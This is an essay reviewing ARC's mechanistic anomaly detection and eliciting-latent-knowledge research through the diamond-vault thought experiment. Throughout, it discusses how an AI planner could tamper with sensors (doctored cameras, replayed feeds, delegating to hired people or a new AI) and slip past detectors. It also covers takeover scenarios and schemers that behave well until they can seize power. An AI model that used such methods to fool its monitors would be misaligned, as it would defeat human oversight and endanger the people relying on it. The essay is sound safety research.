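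Such worlds are easy to describe because the rule can drop any honest mechanism that is as rare in the trusted data as tampering. The earlier example avoided this only because stopped thefts were fairly common. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted data, no ε will separate stopped thefts from tampering.

### New ways to keep the diamond safe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raises this objection to its own method. The trusted data contain no attempted thefts, but the predictor models how a clever defence would stop one, so π includes a part that accounts for this. When the AI system proposes such a defence, the rule can drop that part, still explain nearly all the trusted behaviour, and give the plan a score of 0. ARC says its method may "work too well", because it would flag a creative defence as readily as a doctored camera.

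The Game of Life has the same problem. A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. If a gun forms by chance and fires along the diagonal, each glider does travel from sensor A to sensor B. But in the Alignment Research Center's explanation, the gliders also form in the random starting grid, and these did not. The center's post on gliders points out that the scientists could fix this by adding labelled examples of glider guns to their data. They may have no such examples, because glider guns might appear only in worlds with complex AI systems that could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people doing the labelling. The owners of the vault would have the same trouble labelling clever defences.

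In Matolcsi's version, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted data, to grab the diamond. The AI system shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could count this as the usual reason while excluding tampering. The original rule has no such boundary. It caught the atom-for-atom replica by leaving large disturbances out of the explanation, and a battle between two swarms is also a large disturbance.

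Matolcsi reports that his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) agreed with him about the nanobots but thought only something fairly outlandish would cause a false alarm. He expects one whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. He also wonders whether this is a real disagreement, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. An ARC researcher later wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work.

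Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, thinks that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. If people ask an AI system for a safe cancer cure, they have no earlier cures to compare it with, so there is no normal reason for the cure to work. Christiano replies that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. Vaniver had anticipated this answer and doubted that it would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. There is no trusted footage of a working Dyson sphere, and Christiano's reply does not discuss that case.

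To apply Christiano's distinction, the method has to ignore how the patient became healthy and examine only how a healthy patient comes to appear on camera. Xu's proposal to leave the AI system's planning out of the test is not enough. In Filan's example, the devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI system beats him at chess. Even if the test starts from the chosen moves, the predictor has to work out that they win the game before it can predict that the diamond survives. Xu concedes that this is probably a different mechanism from building a wall.

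### How many false alarms are tolerable

ARC thinks the method would be useful even if it rejected every new way of protecting the diamond, though it would not then solve ELK. An AI could still carry out plans too complicated for people to follow, as long as the diamond appeared on camera through the same mechanism as before. To catch deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people look at them.

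In Xu's description of such oversight, the owners would list every mechanism that operated in the trusted data and flag anything else. People would inspect each flagged case, add the mechanism to the list if it is harmless, and retrain the model if it is not. This would give them time to deal with a system that suddenly starts acting against them, if the world changes slowly and pausing the system does no harm. It wouldn't help with a plan so complicated that people can't tell whether it protects the diamond or only makes it look safe.

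Xu estimates that with a million trusted samples, the rate of false alarms would be about one in a million, since anything more common would probably have appeared in the samples. This holds for any single mechanism, but if there are many rare mechanisms, almost every new case may use one that is missing from the samples. With a billion equally common mechanisms, a million samples can include at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new cases would use a missing one.

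Xu's estimate therefore also depends on the claim that a model handles most new facts with a modest number of familiar methods. For example, a model that has learned to add can add numbers larger than any it has seen, and an AI journalist can report an unexpected coup the way it reports other news. *MAD Agenda*, a blog post that proposes mathematical conjectures about mechanistic anomaly detection, likewise distinguishes it from detecting inputs unlike the training data.

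Filan doubts that this covers a system facing a truly new problem, such as a military command whose own troops have just rebelled. At a very general level, the system arguably reasons in the same way as before, but so does a schemer that behaves well until it can seize power.

ARC gives an example in which its rule flags even ordinary cases. Suppose the diamond stays on camera because of a billion equally common types of object permanence, and ε is one in a billion. In a new case, the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168. An explanation that omits that type can still account for all but a billionth of the trusted behaviour, so the case scores 0. The same is true of every other type, so the rule flags everything, including the trusted data.

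One remedy ARC suggests is a smaller ε, which would stop the rule from dropping any type. But ε must stay above the rate of tampering, so the owners would need trusted data in which tampering is rarer than one case in a billion. By Xu's reasoning, confirming this would take more than a billion clean samples.

Alternatively, they could ask the AI system for a range of plans that rely on the various types about as often as the trusted data do. Tampering would then presumably be as rare among the plans as in the data. This would restrain a planner that would otherwise pick whichever mechanism is easiest to exploit, but it would also rule out mechanisms absent from the trusted data, so it can't save the clever defence.

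### Splitting an explanation by an irrelevant fact

The same problem arises with a single mechanism if an explanation can divide it arbitrarily. Let *X* be a fact unrelated to the diamond, such as a particular pattern of light and dark in ten background pixels. The argument that the diamond stays put and therefore appears on camera can be split into two arguments, one for cases where *X* holds and one for all other cases.

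Suppose each of the ten pixels is equally likely to be light or dark, independently of the others. About one trusted picture in 1,024 then has the same pattern as a given new picture. An argument that assumes a picture can have any pattern but that one explains about 99.902% of the trusted behaviour, which is enough when ε is 0.001, but it does not cover the new picture. Since one can choose *X* to fit any new picture, the rule will flag every new picture.

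Ordinary logic permits this kind of split. To prove that *Y* is common, one can prove that *X* is common and that *X* implies *Y*, even if the second proof never uses *X*. ARC hopes that the right notion of explanation will prevent such splits from causing false alarms, and considers two ways plausible:

- **Ignoring unused assumptions.** If the argument from *X* to *Y* never uses *X*, one can carry it out just as well when *X* is false. The argument would then count as covering those cases too.
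- **Taking parts from one explanation.** Instead of considering every possible argument, the method finds one explanation π and considers only its parts. If π never mentions *X*, then "*X* is common, and *X* implies *Y*" is not a part of π.

Ignoring unused assumptions should not let tampering through, because the normal argument does use the assumption that light from the diamond reaches the camera. The remedy helps less if *X* makes even a small difference. If the predictor recognises diamonds slightly differently against a dark background, the argument depends on the pixels, and there is a legitimate reason to mention them in π. A network full of overlapping rules of thumb could contain many such dependencies.

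### Using two sensors to locate the diamond

ARC sees no way to fix the problem of the clever defence if there is only one sensor. The normal reason for the sensor's reading is a chain of events from the absence of robbers to the safe diamond to the picture, and nothing in the reading shows which link the owners care about.

Two sensors give the owners a way to locate the diamond. A camera and a pressure plate both respond to it, so their histories meet at the fact that the diamond is safe. Whatever happened earlier, such as the absence of thieves or the defeat of one, matters only because it leads to that fact. ARC therefore looks for the latest common cause of the two readings. The modified rule considers only sub-explanations that do all of the following:

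1. They explain at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted data where both sensors show a diamond.
2. They explain why the camera shows a diamond in the new case.
3. They explain why the plate shows a diamond in the new case.

Among these, the rule finds the sub-explanation that least explains why both sensors show a diamond in the new case. It flags the case if that sub-explanation explains little of the result.

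A sub-explanation can explain each reading without explaining both together, although this seems contradictory. Under cumulant propagation, it can keep the links from a cause to each sensor and drop the link to both together, as in the earlier example of the camera and the plate. The table shows what a sub-explanation has to keep in each kind of new case.

| Link in π | New case is a clever defence | New case is tampering |
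|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Keep | Keep |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Keep | Can drop |
| Diamond safe → each sensor separately | Keep | Keep |
| Diamond safe → both sensors together | Keep | Keep |
| Tampering → each sensor separately | Can drop | Keep |
| Tampering → both sensors together | Can drop | Can drop |
| Does what remains explain both readings together? | Yes | No |

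If the new case is a clever defence, the sub-explanation can account for the camera only by including the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. It also needs the joint link from a safe diamond to both sensors, because that link explains the trusted data. Together these imply that both sensors show a diamond, so the plan passes. If the new case is tampering, the sub-explanation must include the fact that the robber set off the camera and the fact that the robber set off the plate. It can still leave out the joint effect of tampering, which was negligible in the trusted data, so the rule flags the plan.

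Xu gives Filan an example with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops a robber. Levers 4 and 5 each turn on one of the two sensors. No robber appeared in the trusted data, but one is on the way. A planner that wants both sensors on at the lowest cost will pull levers 4 and 5 for two dollars instead of building the wall for three. The original rule flags both plans, which leaves the AI system with no plan it can carry out. The modified rule flags the two-dollar plan and allows the wall.

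If the planner pulled all five levers, the diamond would be safe, but the modified rule would probably flag the plan because a sub-explanation could attribute each reading to its own lever and leave out the wall. This false alarm would do little harm, because using the wall alone takes less effort and would not be flagged.

In the Game of Life, the same approach should recognise a glider from a glider gun. Any explanation of why B fires has to include a glider passing through A and meeting no debris, and the explanation of the trusted data already includes this as a cause of the A-B pattern. ARC also hopes to recognise a glider that gets through only because some machinery clears the debris ahead of it. If a glider crashes after A and the wreckage happens to send a new one towards B, the method should flag the pattern. It would probably also flag a glider that hits one piece of debris and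 is repaired by another, unless such recoveries were common in the trusted data.

### What the repair leaves undefined

ARC says it cannot properly evaluate the repair while its account of explanation is so informal, and it has mostly set the idea aside until that changes. For example, it is unclear what a correlation in a single case means outside cumulant propagation. Xu avoids the word "correlation" by asking why both sensors are on, but the rule still needs explanations that account for each sensor being on without accounting for both being on. Xu thinks the main risk is that it makes no sense to speak of something appearing on camera for the normal reason but being there for any reason.

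The repair also assumes that π represents "the diamond is safe" as a single fact. In the earlier algebra, the camera read *D* + *N*₁ and the plate read *D* + *N*₂, where *D* stood for the diamond and *N*₁ and *N*₂ for anything else that sets off a sensor. *D* can be split into *Q* + *C*, where *Q* is 1 when nobody attempts a theft and *C* is 1 when a clever defence stops one. If the predictor computes *D* first, both sensors show a diamond when *D* + *N*₁*N*₂ is 1. An explanation that includes *C* in each reading then also includes it in the joint result.

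But suppose π handles the two kinds of safety separately all the way to the sensors. The product of the readings is then

*Q*² + *C*² + *N*₁*N*₂,

because the other terms are always zero. *C* was almost always zero in the trusted data, so a sub-explanation can drop *C*² as easily as *N*₁*N*₂, and the rule flags the clever defence again. This is the splitting problem with the clever defence as *X*. Ignoring unused assumptions would solve it if the path from a safe diamond to the sensors never depends on why the diamond is safe. If the predictor really does compute the two cases with different circuits, it would not.

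A breaker can also exploit the choice of common cause. Suppose a robber leaves a fake with the right look and weight. The rule can flag the theft if the latest common cause in the predictor is "this diamond is still on the plate", because the fake does not satisfy it. But the fake does satisfy "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate", so the rule clears the theft if that is the latest common cause. The original rule would have caught this fake, because it could drop the step in which the robber made it. The repair removes false alarms by ignoring how the common cause came about, but this may also let some tampering through. ARC expects the real world to offer far more relationships for picking out the diamond than two sensors do, but does not say how many would be enough.

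Improvements to the sensors are another difficulty. Filan points out that an AI system that does a good job for humanity could change how the sensors work by making electronics more reliable or helping people think more clearly. Xu's fallback is to let people design all the upgrades. If they add a sixth camera, the AI system ignores it until they have collected new trusted data in which all six cameras show that people are alive. They can use the first five cameras to check those data, as long as they never replace every camera at once. Xu says he has not thought much about this and considers it outside the current scope of the work.

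### Deleting parts of a plan

Matolcsi describes a later proposal that gives the predictor parts of a plan and flags the plan if any part leads to sensors that contradict each other. If an honest plan to protect the diamond includes locking the door, deleting that step lets the robber take the diamond, and every camera shows an empty vault. Deleting half of a plan to doctor two cameras leaves only one of them showing a diamond, so the cameras disagree. Matolcsi thinks the two-sensor repair was a precursor of this idea.

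Xu's levers show the difference:

| Plan | Levers kept | First sensor | Second sensor | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1, 2 and 3 | On | On | Yes |
| Wall | 1 and 2 | Off | Off | Yes |
| Tampering | 4 and 5 | On | On | Yes |
| Tampering | 4 | On | Off | No |

The test does not depend on how often a mechanism occurred in the trusted data, so it does not have to flag a defence just because it is new. Matolcsi calls the idea clever and thinks it could be useful in some cases, but has several objections.

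He doesn't see what it has to do with heuristic explanations. Anyone could delete random parts of a plan and run the predictor again. Researchers could also add noise to a model's activations and look for signs of deception, which he considers very promising. As he understands it, ARC hoped a good explanation would offer a more principled way to delete the reasons why a plan works instead of the steps of the plan. As far as he knows, nobody worked out how to do this. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal.

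The number of parts to check also grows exponentially, so a plan with 100 steps has more than 10³⁰ subsets. Matolcsi is not very worried, because he expects some efficient search to work. Deleting one step at a time is enough for the levers, but it would miss a plan that tampers with each camera in two independent ways, since deleting any single step would leave every reading unchanged.

Delegated tampering is harder to catch. If the AI system hires people to doctor the cameras, or builds another AI system to do it, then with part of the plan deleted they will probably do either the whole job or none of it, and the sensor readings agree in both cases. A single command that replaces every camera feed with old footage would escape detection for the same reason.

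Here ARC has the outline of a reply. If it deleted parts of the explanation, such as the claim that the hired people will doctor the second camera, the forecast would become inconsistent. But this works only if π specifies what the hired people do to each camera, and it may include only the claims that they are competent and have a reason to produce a good picture.

Matolcsi also asks what happens if the test deletes part of the explanation of an honest plan, such as the fact that gravity is constant. Without gravity, the diamond would weigh nothing on the plate but could still appear on camera, so the sensors would disagree and the test would flag the plan. The builder could answer that the test should follow ARC's rule and delete only what the trusted behaviour doesn't depend on. The plate depends on gravity in every trusted case, so the test would have to keep gravity. But the test could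 then delete, piece by piece, a clever defence that never occurred in the trusted data. Whether the sensors would still agree depends on how π divides that defence.

The remaining objection involves a robber who plans to steal the diamond and doctor both cameras to hide the theft. The AI system responds by locking the door and guarding each camera. Deleting the lock and the guard on the second camera lets the robber take the diamond and doctor that camera, so the first camera shows an empty vault and the second shows a diamond. The test flags the plan even though every step of it was honest. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution. The case is realistic, since any robber who wants to hide a theft has a reason to attack the cameras.

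## What remains if a counterexample stands

The objections so far differ in severity. A method that flags every new defence still catches tampering, and a method that can't find explanations for large models may work on small ones. The worst outcome would be a case where no efficient algorithm can tell tampering from honest protection. Nobody has described such a case for a realistic predictor, but Christiano argues that it would undermine much more than mechanistic anomaly detection.

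That wider damage depends on what the counterexample is about. A single circuit, perhaps from number theory, could refute the conjecture that any two distinct mechanisms have an efficient discriminator, but it might have nothing to do with cameras. ARC says it would then look for some further feature that sets tampering apart, so ELK might still have a solution. The counterexample threatens other methods only if tampering itself is the mechanism that nobody can distinguish.

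### Other methods that would fail

A planner that picks whichever plan looks best needs a way to reject tampering. As robbers become more sophisticated, honest protection gets harder, and ARC expects bad plans to eventually outnumber good ones. The check for tampering also has to be fast, because if only one good-looking plan in a million is honest, the owners will run the check about a million times on average to find an honest plan.

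The methods in the ELK report all try to reward a reporter for honest answers, but gradient descent can't learn a discriminator that doesn't exist. ARC adds that even correct labels for every training case, however complicated, would not help. A human simulator would get some of those cases wrong, but no honest reporter could replace it.

This argument works against a reporter that must always be right. It is weaker against one that only has to be right most of the time, because many problems with no known efficient general solution are easy in typical cases. Perfect labels might therefore produce a reporter that catches most tampering, though a planner that searched hard enough would find the plans it misses. If a discriminator exists but is hard to find, perfect labels might make it possible to find one through training.

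Interpretability research has the same limit. ARC argues that without a discriminator, a person could understand everything the predictor does and still be unable to tell whether it approves a plan because of tampering. That person might notice that the predictor treats plans with and without tampering alike, and could advise the owners not to use it for planning, but the problem would remain unsolved.

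In debate, two AI systems argue about a plan and a person judges between them. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that work on parts of it. ARC expects both methods to end up searching for models of the world that people can follow with such help, but the most accurate predictors may be opaque. If neither debater can tell whether an opaque predictor has approved tampering, neither can alert the judge.

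The owners could refuse to use opaque predictors. Their system would plan less well, but it might never tamper, and weaker planning is a much less serious failure than a stolen diamond. ARC worries that other developers would use the opaque predictors anyway. Debate would therefore need either coordination among developers or understandable models that are nearly as good as the opaque ones.

Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants to help people evaluate a more capable system, which can then help them evaluate the next one. If people can trust their sensors, they can judge a system's results without understanding its predictor. But they and their assistants would have to protect those sensors from an attacker that plans with opaque predictors, which they cannot safely use themselves. ARC thinks it very plausible that they could, but says this probably requires substantial further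 assumptions about the world.

Other researchers study how training shapes a model's habits and values. ARC replies that if planning with an opaque predictor is an effective way to make decisions, developers will either build systems that do it or train systems that learn to do it internally. This reply depends on how effective such planning is. A system that mostly repeated habits from honest examples might rarely look for new plans, but it would presumably be worse at tasks it had seen no examples of.

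ARC concludes that any method meant to work at every level of capability would have to use some further fact about tampering or good decision-making. It also thinks these problems could remain manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. That estimate covers every way they might break down, including people being unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when shown it.

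### Whether the model knows

In his interview with Filan, Xu imagines a single survivor of an AI takeover, trapped in a box with access to every sensor people ever made. The AI has hacked them all, so the survivor can't tell whether anyone else is alive. Xu hopes to prevent this by checking whether the AI "knew that the humans were dead" because its reasoning involved killing them. But that check would find nothing if the AI chose its plan with a predictor that handles living people and faked readings the same way.

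As with the Fermat test, one could say that this isn't a failure to elicit knowledge, because there is no knowledge to elicit. Christiano resists that conclusion while "knowledge" is so vague, but could accept it if he had a clear definition. He compares the case to an AI system that starts a nuclear war in the same way a similarly competent human would, which he wouldn't call an alignment failure. But the system in this case is quite competent in the ordinary sense. It would carry out creative and effective plans that disempower humanity, and Christiano wants to avoid that whatever it is called.

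His argument is a good reason to work on the case, but it doesn't settle whether the model knows. If the model doesn't know, even a complete solution to ELK would not protect the owners. A reporter that truthfully answered "I can't tell whether the diamond is there" would not help, because it would have to give the same answer about honest plans. The owners would then have to accept every plan or reject every plan.

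### Making the sensors harder to fool

If mechanisms can be indistinguishable, ARC has three fallbacks. The most direct is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task itself. The owners would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and have people try to defeat them. Christiano remarks that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace.

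This is more promising than it sounds, for several reasons. The owners can use AI systems to design and test the sensors, so the contest is between systems that plan with opaque predictors and all other AI systems. The owners only need to settle a debate about whether a particular record of actions and observations could be the result of tampering, not build an alarm that always detects a robot rebellion. They can also reject anything unnecessarily strange. Many of the most worrying plans involve creating a new agent to do the tampering, and the owners can watch for signs of that.

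A commenter on ARC's post suggests putting a security tag inside the diamond. The tag would hold a secret key and use a laser to prove continually to the camera that it was still there. A thief would have to extract the key or reroute the signal between two frames. One reply is that cryptography helps greatly against a model that intercepts signals on their way into the data centre, but does less to protect the tag, because some sensor must still notice the theft in time for the tag to destroy its key.

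ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how a robber could stop owners from exposing tampering by experiment. The robber may have compromised the sensors that record the result so thoroughly that no action can repair them, or compromised the controls so that people approve one experiment and see something else. The owners could try using the same sensors and controls as the AI system, hoping that anyone who disabled those would disable the system too.

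ARC has two larger worries about relying on sensors. First, the result depends on what the predictor treats as a sensor reading. If it predicts whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, a successful rebellion could erase the evidence there, however well the owners had guarded the cameras. Second, the most capable AI systems would, in a strong sense, want to tamper. Only the balance of physical power would stop them, and a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset it.

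In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers estimating what people would discover if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. If such estimates were good, the sensors would need to be reliable only in that hypothetical investigation, not while the systems were running. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

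### Detecting deliberate tampering

Another fallback is to build sensors that can only be fooled deliberately, and then to detect deliberate attempts to fool them. Sensors that withstand random actions are much easier to build than sensors that withstand a powerful AI system. If random actions never fool the sensors, an opaque predictor is dangerous only when combined with a proposer, an algorithm that suggests actions with an unusually high chance of tampering.

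Any competent proposer will raise that chance a little, because competent actions are more likely than random ones to achieve almost anything. The owners would therefore have to strengthen the sensors until only a proposer aiming to tamper could succeed. They would also have to show that such a proposer can distinguish tampering from honest protection, even though the predictor can't.

Carmichael numbers, the composites that pass the Fermat primality test, suggest why this might be true. A random number is very unlikely to be one. A program could deliberately produce one by multiplying suitable primes, such as 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729, but it would then have the factors and could report that the result isn't prime. ARC notes that the primality example does not carry over easily to proposers, which may mean that proposers are a different kind of problem.

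ARC still regards this second step as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer might be able to find successful plans without distinguishing them either. For example, if training rewards a proposer for every plan that makes the diamond look safe, the proposer might learn features that honest plans and tampering have in common.

An AI can also tamper without knowing how, simply by building another agent whose goal is to tamper. A proposer might suggest this by accident, so improving the sensors can't eliminate the risk. ARC answers that if the new agent has to tamper deliberately, some efficient procedure for detecting the tampering must exist. It thinks a method that works without outside agents could plausibly extend to them. But the owners have to decide whether to approve the plan before the agent exists, so they would have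 to find evidence of tampering in the predictor's forecast of what the agent will do.

### Checking that the model knows

The remaining fallback is to try to turn the dispute about knowledge into a test. Researchers would define "knowledge" so that a dangerous AI system counts as knowing that it is disempowering people. They would then design a method to detect any tampering the system knows about, and check that the system understands its situation well enough for the method to apply.

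ARC sketches two such checks. One is to look for a mechanical understanding of the things a model predicts, such as how a diamond, a lock and a camera affect one another. ARC hopes to show that a model with this understanding can't resemble the Fermat test. The other is to define knowledge by the ability to answer certain questions honestly, including questions about what is happening in the world. The owners would monitor how hard it was for each model to answer and treat any increase as a warning.

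Christiano calls this approach a vague catch-all, and nobody has supplied the definition it needs. Monitoring answers is also weak because people can grade only the answers they can check. A human simulator answers all of those correctly without reporting what the predictor knows, so a model could pass the test without telling the owners about the tampering. Checking for mechanical understanding would avoid this problem, but someone would have to recognise that understanding inside a large network.

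Still, testing a model for understanding is better than defining tampering without knowledge as outside the problem, which does nothing about the tampering. With a test, owners may at least discover that their model lacks understanding.

### What the method offers without a guarantee

A method that fails in the worst case may work on the models people actually build. ARC attributes most of the expected value of its work to outcomes short of a decisive solution. In ARC's view, if researchers could define explanations and use them to judge new cases, but could not find explanations for arbitrary models, they would still have algorithms that find explanations in practice and solutions to several other problems in AI safety.

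These benefits would be smaller if the problem were indistinguishable mechanisms, because judging new cases would also fail. Researchers could then rely on the method only for models whose mechanisms can be told apart. Such models may be common, since the worrying examples come from mathematics and seem bizarre as descriptions of the physical world.

A definition of "explanation" would also give interpretability researchers a precise target. ARC gives the deliberately simple example of a single neuron that represents the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. Researchers would confirm that the neuron makes faces appear in the forecast, and that it fires when they would expect a person to be there. If it captures the model's belief, it will stay off when somebody shows the camera a picture of a face. ARC doesn't expect such a neuron to exist, but thinks finding the belief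 would be the hard part however the model stored it.

Nobody has to understand the explanation, but this target may still be harder in one way than the usual aims of interpretability, because an explanation that satisfies people might not be a valid heuristic argument. With a precise standard, researchers can at least tell when the work is unfinished. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, one with only 432 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

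Imperfect detectors can be useful. Johnston and colleagues propose using them to flag anomalous training signals, which people can then investigate or discard. A detector that removed most of the bad signals would still improve training. But their detectors worked well on only some tasks.

Researchers can also learn when a detector is likely to fail. In a follow-up to its work on models that answer accurately for Alice and unreliably for Bob, EleutherAI measured the distance between the average activations in the two contexts. This distance predicted the detectors' performance well, and it was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where detection often failed, than in Mistral 7B. Developers with examples of both behaviours could measure this distance before trusting a detector, but the vault's owners have no examples of tampering to compare.

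An explanation could reveal other weak points in a model, because it lists the assumptions on which the model's good performance depends. Christiano expects that one could find some inputs that make a chess program fail by working out which assumptions the program relies on and then violating them. A proof that no explanation exists for some model would also be useful, because it would help interpretability researchers understand the difficulty they face. *MAD Agenda* also counts refuting its conjectures as progress.

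Even a decisive counterexample to anomaly detection would leave much of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current work intact. An ARC researcher describes a plan in which developers estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This plan does not require anomaly detection, but it still faces the underlying difficulty. The researcher writes that an AI system must make the world better rather than just convince its user that it has, and that telling these apart is a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle.

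### Whether the hard part has only moved

A sceptic can object that ARC has solved nothing by reducing the problem to finding explanations, because finding them was always the hard part. ARC itself raises this objection and calls it a "shell game". If the objection is right, solving the other steps will bring none of the benefits above. ARC's own example partly supports it, because little remains to be done once researchers have found the neuron that represents a person.

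ARC's main answer is that defining "explanation" would make finding one a well-posed search problem. People have traditionally found alignment difficult partly because they can't say exactly what they want an AI system to do. ARC argues that turning the problem into a search would remove part of that difficulty, even if the search proved intractable.

This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing has changed, but it depends on a definition that ARC does not yet have. It also gives no reason to expect the search to succeed, because a well-defined problem, such as breaking a good cipher, can still be impossible to solve in practice.

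At the time of that answer, ARC expected to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on finding explanations, even though it considered finding them the main technical risk. It thought the question would be easier to discuss with a better definition. The sceptic could reasonably have objected that ARC was putting off the hardest part. That objection is weaker now. *Returning to ARC* describes finding explanations as one of the two bets the whole plan depends on, and puts its chance of success below one half. Christiano adds that ARC will give up any method that doesn't scale as well as training does, and thinks there is a significant probability that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6–12 months.
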